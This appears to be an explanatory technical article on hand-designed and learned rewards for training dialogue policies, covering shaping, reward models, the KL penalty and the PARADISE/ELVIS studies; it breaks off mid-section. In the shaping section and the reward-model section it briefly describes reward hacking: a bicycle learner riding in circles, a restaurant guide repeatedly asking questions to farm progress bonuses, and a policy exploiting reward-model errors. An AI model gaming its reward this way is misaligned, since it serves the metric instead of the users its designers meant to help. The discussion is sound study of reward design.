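# Learned and hand-designed rewards for training dialogue systems

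## Dialogue policies, rewards and how policies are compared

A dialogue system is a computer program that holds a conversation with a person, in speech or in text. Examples include the telephone systems of the late 1990s that gave out train times and read e-mail aloud, and today's chat assistants, which write computer code and explain tax forms. At each turn, the system has to choose what to do next, and the rule or model that makes this choice is its dialogue policy. Engineers can write a policy by hand, as a flow chart, or let the program find one by reinforcement learning. In this branch of machine learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number called the reward for the result, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring higher rewards.

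Reinforcement learning optimises a policy for whatever the reward measures, so the source of the reward matters a great deal. A designer can write the reward's terms and weights (a hand-designed reward), or fit them to data such as users' ratings, users' reactions or the behaviour of experts (a learned reward). Researchers have used both kinds since around 2000. Determining which kind produces better policies requires defining some terms and being careful about what "better" means.

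### The policy as a decision-maker

Levin and Pieraccini proposed in 1997 that a program could treat conversation as a series of decisions and learn to make them well. Frampton and Lemon (2009), in *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trace the later work in the field back to that proposal. In a system that finds restaurants, for example, the state is a record of which slots (area, price range, kind of food) the user has filled and which of them the system has confirmed. The system's actions include asking for a slot, confirming one, searching the database and presenting a result. The policy picks an action for each state. The user then answers, the state changes and the system receives a reward, which may be zero. Researchers call this arrangement a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state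 and action.

Training aims at the return, the sum of the rewards over a whole dialogue. Kwan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods*, write the quantity to maximise as

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_{t}\,\middle|\,s_{0}=s\right]$$

Here π is the policy, s the dialogue's starting state, r_t the reward at turn t and T the last turn; 𝔼 is the average over all the ways the conversation may go. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?* (2021) reports that the most common reward for task-oriented systems is −1 for every turn and +20 for success at the end. With this reward, a booking that succeeds on the eighth turn has a return of 12 without discounting and about 7.2 with γ = 0.95.

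Adding up rewards over the whole dialogue lets a policy accept a lower reward now for a higher one later. A confirming question ("Did you say Boston?") takes an extra turn, so a policy that maximised only the next reward would never ask it. A policy that maximises the return will ask whenever the penalty for the extra turn is smaller than the expected loss from booking the wrong train. Kwan and colleagues point out that plain imitation of recorded dialogues does not plan ahead in this way, since it copies the next move without accounting for its consequences. Learning to plan ahead is difficult because the informative reward often arrives only at the end, and the learning algorithm has to determine which of many earlier moves led to it.

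A spoken dialogue system may misrecognise what its user says. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, put the error rate of speech recognisers at 15 to 30 per cent of words in many real settings, such as cars and public places. Recognisers have improved since, but the framework adopted to handle those errors, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), is still the standard way to describe a system that cannot be sure what its user wants. In a POMDP the system never observes the true state, so it keeps a belief state, which gives a probability for every state the conversation might be in, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each user turn. Suppose the system gives 60 per cent to "north" and 40 per cent to "south" as the area the user wants, and then receives "south" from a recogniser that is right four times in five. The weights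 become 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the probability of "south" rises to about 73 per cent. Reward and return keep their meaning, but the policy now takes the whole belief state as its input. It might ask the user to confirm the area at 73 per cent and go straight to the search at 98 per cent.

Restaurant finders and ticket-booking systems are task-oriented. The user has a goal that a short list of slots can describe, and anyone who knows the goal can check whether the system met it. Open-ended assistants have no such list. Their policy is a language model, a neural network that produces text one fragment at a time. The state is the text of the conversation so far, and the action is a whole reply. There are too many possible replies to list, and a request such as "help me write to my sister" has no single correct answer to check them against. This is a large part of why developers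 of assistants turned to learned rewards.

Designers of different dialogue systems may want opposite values of the same measurement. Gao, Galley and Li (2018) write in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* that a task-oriented system should keep the number of turns low, while a social chatbot should keep it high, because its designers treat a long conversation as a sign of engagement.

### Where the training dialogues come from

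A learner needs many conversations, including bad ones, because it learns what works by trying moves that may turn out to be poor. Researchers can pay people to take part, in a laboratory or through a crowd-working site, and assign each participant a task so that they know what the participant was supposed to obtain. But paid dialogues are expensive, and Gao and colleagues consider it impractical to train a policy directly on recruited people except in fairly simple applications. Frampton and Lemon describe an experiment with NJFun, a spoken guide to leisure activities in New Jersey, in which 54 people supplied 311 training dialogues. From these, Singh and colleagues (2002) learned a choice between two actions in each of 42 states, while every other decision stayed hand-coded.

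Real users have their own goals, and a deployed service has far more users than any laboratory. But a policy that is still exploring will take unreasonable actions, and few customers will tolerate them.

Most researchers train dialogue policies on a user simulator, a program that plays the user at almost no cost per dialogue. The popular agenda-based simulator starts each dialogue with a random goal, such as booking three tickets for a certain film tomorrow after finding out the cinema and starting time. It keeps a stack of things left to say, and rules or fitted probabilities determine how the stack changes after each system turn. Data-driven simulators learn from recorded conversations to predict the user's next move. The newest simulators are large language models prompted to play a customer.

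A policy can overfit to its user simulator. Gao and colleagues report that such policies may do poorly with another simulator or with people, and they call the gap between simulated and human users the major limitation of the approach. Simulators built on language models have not closed this gap. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, in which a language-model agent handles airline and retail requests from a simulated customer. The study had 451 people play the customer on 165 tasks, and also ran 31 simulators against the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of cases with people. Most of the general-purpose simulators gave it a higher rate, up to 77.8 per cent. The transcripts show the reason. Among the human turns, 29 per cent were short and 15 per cent were polite, but when GPT-4o played the customer, 1 per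 cent were short and 49 per cent were polite. The participants were paid to play a part, so real customers may well differ from the simulators even more.

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person plays the system while users believe they are talking to a machine. Researchers can therefore collect dialogues before a working system exists. The dialogues also record what a competent human would do in each situation. Researchers can use these expert demonstrations for imitation or for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from expert behaviour. However, a person understands far more than a speech recogniser does, so the wizard seldom has to deal with the misunderstandings that a machine often faces, unless the experimenters garble the input on purpose.

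### Reward models and the KL penalty

For open-ended assistants the learned reward usually starts from comparisons. Developers show people two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better, a question that most people find easier than giving each reply a mark out of ten. A reward model, typically a language model altered to output a single number, then learns to reproduce the choices. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

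$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂ for prompt x, and r is the reward model's score. Only the difference between the scores matters, so the scale has no natural zero. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if y₁ scores 1 point higher and 88 per cent if it scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The trained model can then score any reply, including those that nobody compared. The formula also assumes that all raters share one scale of quality, so where two groups want different things, the model learns a compromise between them.

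A policy that maximises such a score without restraint tends to drift towards text unlike anything the raters saw, where the reward model is guessing. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where π is the policy in training, π₀ the model it started from, and the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own replies. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another; it is zero when the two are identical. A reply that the new policy produces ten times as readily as the starting model did loses about 2.3β points. If β is tiny, the policy is free to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and if β is very large it hardly learns anything. Developers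 commonly choose β by trial, so even a reward learned from human choices tends to come with a hand-set weight attached.

### Judging a policy

A policy nearly always scores well on the reward used to train it. A rise in that score is evidence that the learning algorithm works, but hardly evidence about the reward itself. If one policy is trained on a hand-designed reward and another on a learned reward, each will tend to beat the other on its own reward, and the two scores have no common unit. Comparing rewards therefore requires judging each policy by something other than the reward it was trained on. The two policies should also have the same states, actions, learning algorithm and amount of training, because differences in these would affect the results too.

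Early evaluations of learned dialogue policies were limited. Frampton and Lemon fault Levin and colleagues (2000) for testing a flight-information policy on the same simulated user used to train it, with no rival policy and no real people. The NJFun experiment did use people, but it compared its learned policy with random choices, a weak baseline.

Task success is the most common measure. Objective success means that someone checked the outcome of an assigned task against a key, while subjective success means that the user believes the task is done. The two can agree. In experiments on 146 dialogues with TOOT, a train timetable system, Singh and colleagues (1999) obtained very similar results whichever they used as the reward. On τ-bench, the two often disagree. Zhou and colleagues found that users considered 70.6 per cent of the dialogues marked as failures to be successes, and 33 per cent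 of those marked as successes to be failed or only partly successful. The disagreement is partly due to users' errors, since customers cannot look into the shop's database, and partly due to faulty tasks and scoring, which later audits found in that version of τ-bench.

The success score that comes with a simulator is itself hand-designed. Levin and colleagues counted a dialogue as successful if the system presented any data at all, because they assumed that it had understood the request. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter rule in τ-bench, which requires the final database to match a single correct outcome exactly and the agent's replies to contain the required pieces of text. A policy whose hand-designed training reward contained the same rule as the success score has an advantage on that score over a policy trained on user satisfaction.

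The score also depends on the choice of simulator. Seshadri and colleagues tested one agent on 115 retail tasks, changing only the language model that played the customer, and the success rate ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent. A lead of a few points for one policy over another, measured with one simulator, is therefore weak evidence that it is better. Simulators can also underestimate an agent's success with people as well as overestimate it. In a smaller set of 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people in the United States on tasks it had never completed with the simulator, and 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 per cent. The researchers grouped the tasks using only five simulated runs each, so the agent may have failed all five by chance on some tasks, but chance does not easily explain the 21-point drop on the tasks with a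 simulated rate of 60 per cent.

The number of turns is hard to interpret alone, because a short dialogue may be efficient or the user may have given up. Turn count makes sense as a tie-breaker between policies with similar success.

Users' ratings come closest to what designers ultimately care about, and they reflect things that task success does not measure, such as whether the conversation was tiresome. However, they are noisy, and laboratory samples are small. Task completion with NJFun rose from 52 per cent in training to 64 per cent in testing (p < 0.059, marginal by the usual standard), while the users' own evaluations did not differ significantly. With only 21 people in the test group, the study cannot rule out an improvement in satisfaction. Averages also hide differences between users. The agent that Seshadri and colleagues tested succeeded in 50.6 per cent of tasks with American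 speakers of standard English and in 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Replacing human raters with a language model makes ratings cheaper but changes the results. GPT-5.1, which Zhou and colleagues examined in detail, rated the agent as far more human-like than did the people who had talked to it, and slightly underrated its success at the task.

Live tests assign real users at random to one of two policies and compare the outcomes. The users have real errands, and there are enough of them to detect small differences, but some will get the worse system. Because nobody assigned the users' tasks, there is also no known goal to check the results against. The operator can see that a caller hung up after two minutes or called again the next day, but has to guess whether the caller got what they wanted.

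## Hand-designed rewards and why they are hard to specify

Most researchers who trained policies for task-oriented systems wrote the reward themselves, and most of them wrote nearly the same one. Kwan and colleagues list thirteen papers from 2014 to 2018 whose reward gives a large bonus for a successful dialogue, a large penalty for a failed one and a small penalty for each turn. A common variant drops the penalty for failure:

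$$R=20\cdot\mathbb{1}_{\text{success}}-N$$

N is the number of turns, and 𝟙 is 1 if the dialogue succeeded and 0 if it failed, so a dialogue that fails after 3 turns earns −3. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) used this formula in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* to train a telephone system that gives information about roughly 150 restaurants in Cambridge. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (2017) uses it to compare learning algorithms, and ends any dialogue that reaches 25 turns.

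### How many turns a success is worth

The formula makes one success worth 20 turns. Suppose the restaurant guide could ask one more confirmation question before it searches. The question takes 1 point off the reward and raises the expected bonus by 20 times the increase in the probability of success. Other things equal, asking increases the expected reward only if it raises that probability by more than 1/20, or 5 percentage points. With a bonus of 100, the threshold falls to 1 percentage point, and the trained policy will confirm much more readily. If the designer keeps the bonus at 20 but also subtracts 20 points for a failure, success and failure differ by 40 points, and the threshold is 2.5 percentage points. By choosing these numbers, the designer has decided how many extra turns a user should accept for a better chance of getting the right restaurant, though nobody has measured what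 users would accept.

The size of the success bonus also determines when a policy ends a call without completing the task. If each turn carries a penalty of one point and a dialogue will last ten more turns whether or not it succeeds, a bonus of 20 makes continuing worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 50 per cent. With a bonus of 100, the chance only has to be above 10 per cent.

Paek (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, notes that a discount factor by itself encourages short dialogues, and that it can represent a user who hangs up with probability 1 − γ at each turn. A designer who combines it with a penalty per turn therefore discourages length twice. Suppose an eight-turn dialogue has an 80 per cent chance of success and the confirmation question would add a ninth turn. Without discounting, the question must raise that chance by 5 percentage points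 to be worth asking. With γ = 0.99, the value in the 2017 benchmark, it must raise it by about 6 points, and with γ = 0.95 by about 9.

The same weights can determine a system's whole dialogue style. Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, describes ELVIS, an AT&T system that read users their e-mail over the phone. ELVIS could lead the user through a series of narrow questions, or it could wait for the user to say something like "Read me my messages from Kim". In Walker's illustration, the user reaches the right message after four utterances with the first style and two with the second, but the second carries a higher risk of misunderstanding. If the bonus for success is 20, the slower style's success rate has to be over 10 percentage points higher for it to get the better average reward. Raising the bonus to 100 reduces that margin to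 about 2 points.

### Deciding whether a dialogue succeeded

Computing a reward based on task success requires knowing whether the dialogue succeeded. Outside the laboratory, the system isn't given the caller's goal and can only infer it from words that the speech recogniser may have got wrong. In *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012) point out that a program cannot always compute task completion, which makes it an awkward reward for a system that is still learning while it serves callers.

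Even with an assigned task, the key and the user's rating may differ on whether a dialogue succeeded. In an example from Su and colleagues, the task was to find an expensive English restaurant and ask for its phone number and address. The system suggested Cote, and the user asked for the phone number, received it, thanked the system and said goodbye. The dialogue failed by the key because the system never gave the address. The user rated it a success because he had received everything he asked for. If each of the user's three utterances counts as a turn, the dialogue earns −3 by the key and 17 by the user's rating.

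Neither number is clearly right. The system answered every question correctly, so penalising it would not help it understand callers better. Training on the key would favour a policy that reads out the address unasked, which would raise objective success but lengthen the answer for every caller who only wants to phone. The user's rating also has faults. Su and colleagues asked users "Did you find all the information you were looking for?", and a participant who has forgotten half the task can truthfully say yes. Paid participants also answered inconsistently because they were careless. Real users can judge the system against their own goals, but many will not stay on the line to give feedback.

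An earlier precaution was to train only on dialogues for which the key and the user agreed. In the Cambridge experiment, this meant collecting about 700 dialogues to get 500 usable ones. The method also discards dialogues like the one about Cote, so the training set under-represents callers who depart from the script. It still requires a key, so it can't be used with callers whose goals are unknown. Su and colleagues later trained a model to predict success from the course of the dialogue. With this approach, the reward keeps its hand-designed formula, including the hand-set 20 and 1, but the success indicator is learned.

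### Weights set by intuition

Success and turn count are only proxies for how well a dialogue served its user. Walker considered three simple candidates for the reward (user satisfaction, task completion and the user's effort) and concluded that each fails on its own. The effort required depends on the system, the subject and the task, so the same number of turns may be quick for one errand and slow for another. Task completion does not measure tedium. Earlier studies had found that making users confirm every utterance significantly lowered their satisfaction and did not necessarily bring a matching rise in completed tasks. Satisfaction alone leaves out the requirement that the system complete the user's task. Walker wanted to measure how the three relate before training anything. Later sections cover her method and other ways of choosing weights.

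The formula with 20 and −1 combines completion with one measure of effort, so it avoids the crudest of these failures, but it still leaves out a good deal. If two callers both get the right restaurant in eight turns, both dialogues earn 12 points, even if one went smoothly and the other included two misunderstandings and a brusque request to repeat the address. The formula also subtracts one point per turn whether the system asks "Which area?" or reads out nine restaurants. Designers tend to include what they can easily count, and Gao and colleagues mention elapsed time as a common choice. Su and colleagues write that their own reward's focus on task success may be too simplistic for many commercial applications.

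Adding terms makes the formula cover more, but each term needs a weight. *Dialogue Management for Interactive API Search* (2021) describes a system that helps users search software documentation. Its reward subtracts 1 point per turn, a further 0.3 for presenting an unrequested list of results and a further 0.5 for presenting an unrequested page of documentation. An unrequested list is therefore about a third as bad as an extra turn. That is plausible, but another designer could have defended a penalty of 0.1 or 1 just as easily, and the choice would affect how often a policy learned to present lists. During training, the system also earned 10 points for completing the search, received rewards for progress and lost a point whenever the user was unsure. The evaluation used only the penalties for turns, lists and pages. The training reward was chosen to make learning faster, but a policy could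 in principle improve on it while getting worse on the evaluation reward.

Paek, who worked at Microsoft Research, called the reward "perhaps the most hand-crafted aspect" of reinforcement learning for dialogue. He argued that a policy's behaviour is very sensitive to the reward, yet designers almost always set it by intuition. Developers who used reinforcement learning to avoid writing dialogue rules by hand had to write a reward by hand instead, and they usually had less sense of how its values would affect the system. Suppose a customer complains about one odd reply several turns into a call. A developer who wrote the rules can find the relevant line and change it. With a learned policy, fixing the reply may require changing the reward, the states or the discount factor, and any of these changes can alter replies elsewhere. Paek thought that many developers would accept the default reward,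 later be puzzled by the system's behaviour, and be better off writing rules they understood.

He also objected to giving every user the same reward. Someone booking a flight wants to finish quickly, so a penalty per turn makes sense. A caller comparing prices for a holiday may want a longer conversation, which the penalty discourages. Some errors are also worse than others. Acting on a misunderstanding can be worse than rejecting something the system had heard correctly and asking for it again, but the standard formula distinguishes them only by the turns they use and their effect on success. A designer can make the reward depend on the type of user or on signs of frustration, but the system then has to detect these reliably, and the number of states grows.

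Paek's position paper contains no experiments, and he labelled his conclusions as opinions. Arithmetic supports his point about sensitivity, since raising the bonus from 20 to 100 divides the threshold for a confirmation by five. Six years later, El Asri and colleagues still found no general framework for defining the reward, and reported that the definition mostly came from the designer's experience and intuition.

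### Late rewards and potential-based shaping

A bonus that arrives only at the end of a dialogue gives the learning algorithm little to learn from. A policy that starts with random actions will hardly ever succeed, so the reward for nearly every early dialogue is minus the number of turns. A failure in 3 turns then scores better than a failure in 20, and until some dialogues succeed, training mostly favours failing quickly. Kwan and colleagues list such sparse rewards as one reason dialogue policies learn slowly, and tasks that span several domains make the problem worse because the dialogues are longer. Language models trained on human feedback have the same difficulty. Zhang (2025) explains in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* that the reward model typically scores a reply only once it is complete, so it is unclear which words earned the score.

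Rewarding the policy for progress along the way is an obvious remedy that can go badly wrong. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for steering a bicycle towards a goal and did not penalise it for steering away. The program rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres' radius around its starting point, according to Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Similarly, a restaurant guide that earns 5 points whenever the user names a kind of food could keep asking for one. Each time it asks, it gains 5 points and loses 1 for the turn. If it asks 24 times and recommends the right restaurant on the 25th turn, it earns 115 points, against 23 for asking once and then recommending the restaurant.

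Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way of paying for progress that does not have this effect. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher the closer the state seems to success. A turn that takes the dialogue from state s to state s′ then earns, in addition to its ordinary reward,

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

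A rise in potential brings in points, and a fall takes them away again. Over a whole dialogue, from the starting state s₀ to the final state s_{T+1}, the additions come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^{T+1}\,\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential of a finished dialogue to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on the starting state, so it shifts the returns of all policies from that state by the same amount. The best policy therefore stays the best, and a nearly optimal one stays nearly optimal.

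For example, in a two-turn dialogue without discounting, the potential could be 0 before the system knows the kind of food, 5 once it knows, and 0 when the dialogue is over.

| Turn | Ordinary reward | Shaping term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system asks for the kind of food and the user answers | −1 | 5 − 0 = 5 | 4 |
| The system recommends the right restaurant and the dialogue ends | −1 + 20 = 19 | 0 − 5 = −5 | 14 |
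| Whole dialogue | 18 | 0 | 18 |

With shaping, the useful question immediately earns 4 points instead of −1, so the algorithm can learn its value sooner. Asking it again leaves the potential at 5 and earns −1. A policy that skips the question and guesses a restaurant, with a 30 per cent chance of being right, earns an average of 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 5 points with or without shaping, which is still 13 fewer than the policy that asks.

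Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change to the rewards that isn't based on a potential, other than multiplying them by a positive factor, may make a worse policy earn the most reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. A designer who adds progress bonuses that aren't based on a potential therefore has to check that they do no harm in that task.

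The theorem does not provide a good potential. Klassen notes that using the best policy's return from each state as the potential would make learning easy, but someone who knew those returns would have little need for training. Designers therefore have to use estimates. In *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning*, Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) trained neural networks on simulated dialogues to spread the final evaluation over the individual turns. This sped up policy learning with both simulated and real users, and the networks did not require information about the user's goal.

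Shaping makes learning faster, but it preserves every fault of the original reward. In *Findings from Experiments of On-line Joint Reinforcement Learning of Semantic Parser* (2021), users scored each reply between −1 and 1 during the conversation. The system used these scores as potentials, alongside a reward of 20 points for success and −1 per turn. By the sum above, the scores in the middle of the dialogue cancel, so at most the first and last count towards the return, and each changes it by no more than a point. A user's irritation halfway through can therefore affect early learning, but not the return the policy is trained to maximise. A designer who wants politeness to count has to add a term that does not cancel and decide how to weigh politeness against the number of turns.

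### Where hand-designed rewards work well

A hand-designed reward takes little work to produce. It needs no ratings or recorded dialogues, so a team can start training on the first day. It is also easy to inspect. A designer can find the 5-point threshold for a confirmation question with one line of arithmetic, and change it if they dislike it. Finding the equivalent threshold in a neural reward model would require experiments. The formula is stable too, so the same dialogue with the same outcome receives the same reward throughout training.

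Despite his criticism, Paek saw an advantage in having to state the objective explicitly, because developers can then use it as a metric, for example to measure what a new feature contributes. He warned against using it to show that a learned policy beats hand-written rules, because the developers who wrote the rules usually had a different goal. If the rules include a confidence threshold for accepting the speech recogniser's output, a fair comparison would require first tuning that threshold to maximise the same reward.

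These advantages matter most where a program can check success. This is often possible for language-model agents that call functions to carry out tasks such as making a booking or updating a database. *PARL-MT* (2025) trains such an agent over several turns of conversation with a reward that has four hand-weighted terms. The agent earns points for output in the right format, for a call with a valid function name and arguments, and for a call that answers the user's request and leaves the environment in the correct state. It loses a little for each action, which keeps the dialogue short. Apart from the terms for format and validity, this is the same trade-off between success and length that the telephone systems used. The success check can still be wrong, as the faults in τ-bench showed, but developers who find an error can correct the rule.

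Some evidence suggests that a plain success reward can do better than a more detailed one. *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture* (2022) compared three rewards for a system trained together with its simulated user. The simplest gave every turn 1 point if the dialogue succeeded and 0 if it failed. A more detailed one gave 0.1 for each request, took off 0.5 for each repetition and added the proportion of tasks completed. The third mapped the detailed reward into the range from 0 to 1, to rule out scale as the cause of any difference. All three improved on a system trained only by imitation, and the plain success reward gave the best results. The evaluation favoured the policy trained on that reward to the extent that it counted successes by the same rule. The experiment also tried only one set of weights for requests and repetitions,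 so other weights might have done better.

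## Fitting a reward to users' ratings of whole dialogues

Users' ratings can replace a designer's guess about how many turns a success is worth. If enough people rate their conversations, a regression can estimate how much the ratings fall with each extra turn or misunderstanding, and the fitted equation can serve as the reward.

Walker, Litman and colleagues at AT&T set out this method in *PARADISE* (1997), short for "PARAdigm for DIalogue System Evaluation". Its original purpose was to compare systems. Two years earlier, Danieli and Gerbino had tested two train timetable systems. The one that asked callers to confirm explicitly what it had recognized completed more transactions, but its dialogues were about twice as long, and the researchers had no way of telling which difference mattered more.

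### From a survey to an equation

PARADISE starts from recorded dialogues in which users carry out assigned tasks. Each task has a key, which lists the information that the user and the system have to exchange: a departure from Torino, say, an arrival in Milano, the evening, and a train at 8 p.m. Comparing the dialogues with their keys gives a measure of objective success, the kappa coefficient:

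$$\kappa=\frac{P(A)-P(E)}{1-P(E)}$$

P(A) is the proportion of values that match the key, and P(E) is the proportion expected to match by chance. In a made-up example from Walker and colleagues, 79.5 per cent of one system's values match and 7.9 per cent would match by chance, so κ is 0.777. A second system matches 59 per cent and has a κ of 0.555. If the task were to pick one of two equally likely trains, 59 per cent would give a κ of 0.18, because tossing a coin would match 50 per cent.

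The researchers use logs and recordings to measure each dialogue. Some measures concern efficiency, such as the number of utterances or the length of the call, and others concern quality, such as how often the system had to repair a misunderstanding. After the call the user fills in a questionnaire, and the researchers add up the answers to get a satisfaction score.

Seconds and percentages have no common unit, so the researchers normalise every measure by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. A value of +1 then always means one standard deviation above the average. Linear regression finds the weights in

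$$\text{Performance}=\alpha\,N(\kappa)-\sum_i w_i\,N(c_i)$$

where N is the normalisation and the c_i are the costs. It picks the weights that make the squared differences between the equation's predictions and the satisfaction scores as small as possible. Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE* (1998), proposed giving the result back to the system as feedback, so that it could learn from its own calls.

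### Training ELVIS on the equation

Walker fitted a reward to users' ratings of whole dialogues with ELVIS, a telephone e-mail reader. Seventy-three people called it three times each, making 219 training dialogues, and looked for two pieces of information in every call. ELVIS chose at random whether to ask narrow questions or leave the initiative to the caller, which of three ways to summarise a folder, and which of three ways to present several messages that matched a request.

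Callers reported on a web form whether they had completed the task. They also answered questions such as whether the synthetic voice was easy to understand and whether they would use ELVIS regularly. Each answer became a number from 1 to 5, and the sum was the satisfaction score. (Walker gives its range as 8 to 40, which fits eight questions, though she lists nine.)

She then ran a stepwise regression, which keeps only the measures that significantly improve the prediction. Four survived:

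$$\text{Performance}=0.27\,C+0.54\,M-0.09\,B+0.15\,J$$

C is the caller's own report of completion, which in earlier work had predicted satisfaction better than the key had. M is the recognition score, based on how much of the caller's meaning ELVIS understood. If it understood only "read" in "Read my messages from Kim", it had understood one concept out of two. B is the barge-in rate, or how often the caller interrupted, and J is the rejection rate, or how often ELVIS replied that it had not understood. Neither the number of turns nor the elapsed time ended up in the equation.

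Suppose a call has a completion value of +0.5, a recognition score of +1, and barge-in and rejection rates of −0.5 each, all in standard deviations from the average. Its score is

$$0.27(0.5)+0.54(1)-0.09(-0.5)+0.15(-0.5)=0.645$$

An average call scores 0, so this one is well above average, and recognition accounts for 0.54 of the 0.645.

The equation explained 39 per cent of the variance in satisfaction. Walker checked it by repeatedly fitting it to 90 per cent of the dialogues and predicting satisfaction in the rest. It explained an average of 37 per cent of the variance in the dialogues used for fitting and 38 per cent in those held out, so it had not overfitted. The check is weaker evidence about new callers, because a random split can put one person's three calls in both sets.

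The reward for training was the equation's score, given only at the end of each dialogue. Walker used the logs to estimate how often each choice led to each following state, then worked backwards from the end of the dialogue to calculate the expected final reward of every choice. Her simplified state space had 18 states and allowed 1,062,882 policies. The best policy asked narrow questions and, when several messages matched a request, summarised them and began reading the first.

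Six new people then made the same three calls to a version of ELVIS with a fixed policy. Their satisfaction averaged 31.7, compared with 27.5 in training (p = 0.047). But the training average includes calls that used strategies the fixed policy had dropped. Training calls with narrow questions averaged 28.9, so always asking narrow questions would account for a third of the rise. The other 2.8 points come from 18 calls by six people, who may have been generous raters.

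Walker did not train a second policy on a hand-designed reward for comparison, but her averages show roughly which style of initiative such a reward would have favoured. The last two rows of this table apply the standard formula to those averages, with two different bonuses for success.

| Average per training call | Narrow questions | Caller's initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Reported completion | 87% | 80% |
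| User turns | 21.5 | 17.0 |
| Recognition score | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Satisfaction | 28.9 | 25.0 |
| 20 for success, −1 per turn | −4.1 | −1.0 |
| 100 for success, −1 per turn | 65.5 | 63.0 |

Callers were more satisfied with the narrow questions, but the formula with a bonus of 20 scores the other style higher, because 4.5 extra turns outweigh a lead of 7 percentage points in completion. With a bonus above about 64, the narrow questions score higher. The usual weights would therefore have led ELVIS to choose the style that satisfied callers less. Fitting the reward to ratings avoided this mistake, but so would setting the bonus to 100.

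### Reading the weights

The weight on rejections is positive, even though hardly anyone enjoys hearing that the system did not understand. If the rejection rate in the worked example rose by two standard deviations and nothing else changed, the score would increase from 0.645 to 0.945. A regression weight describes the difference between calls that are alike in every other measure, and the recognition score already took rejections into account. So of two calls with the same recognition score, the one with more rejections probably had fewer misunderstandings that ELVIS acted on. Callers may well prefer being asked to repeat themselves to hearing the wrong message. Walker does not comment on the sign, so this explanation is a conjecture.

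The positive weight may be quite accurate as a prediction, but using it as a reward could reward the wrong behavior in a policy that controls how often it rejects users' utterances. ELVIS had a fixed confidence threshold for rejections, so its policy could not exploit the weight directly, but copying the equation into a system that sets its own threshold would be risky.

Barge-ins, in which callers interrupt the system, have a negative weight, yet they rose from 3.7 to 7.8 per call under the new policy while satisfaction also rose. The new policy began reading a message without waiting to be asked, which Walker notes does little harm when callers can interrupt. Interrupting may have been a sign of trouble in many training calls but a convenient way to skip a message in the test. The weights were fitted to calls made under one policy, and changing the policy can change what a measure indicates.

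The equation leaves 61 per cent of the variance in satisfaction unexplained, so its typical error is still 78 per cent as large as the error from guessing the average score every time. Some of this error is harmless because strict and generous raters were spread over the strategies at random, so their differences tend to cancel when the learner averages over many calls. The error is harmful when something that depends on the strategy affects satisfaction without showing up in the four measures. For example, the equation would not penalise a long summary that bored callers if they listened politely to the end.

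Walker could have avoided that omission by using each caller's survey score directly as the reward, though learning would have been noisier. A fitted equation can also score new calls without a survey. For ELVIS, this was mostly not yet possible, because completion came from the web form and people had to check the recordings to measure recognition and barge-ins. Only the rejection rate came straight from the log.

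### A reward from Wizard-of-Oz ratings

Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, fitted a reward before their system existed, whereas Walker needed a working system to collect ratings. Six hidden human operators, called wizards, acted as an in-car music player for 21 people in a driving simulator, who rated the conversation after each task. The wizards could speak their search results or show them on a screen, and they did not always choose well. For example, one responded to a request for "Layla" by displaying a table of 142 versions.

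The rating to be predicted was Task Ease, the average of two questions about how easy the task was. The regression gave

$$\text{Task Ease}=-20.2\,L+11.8\,C+8.7\,P$$

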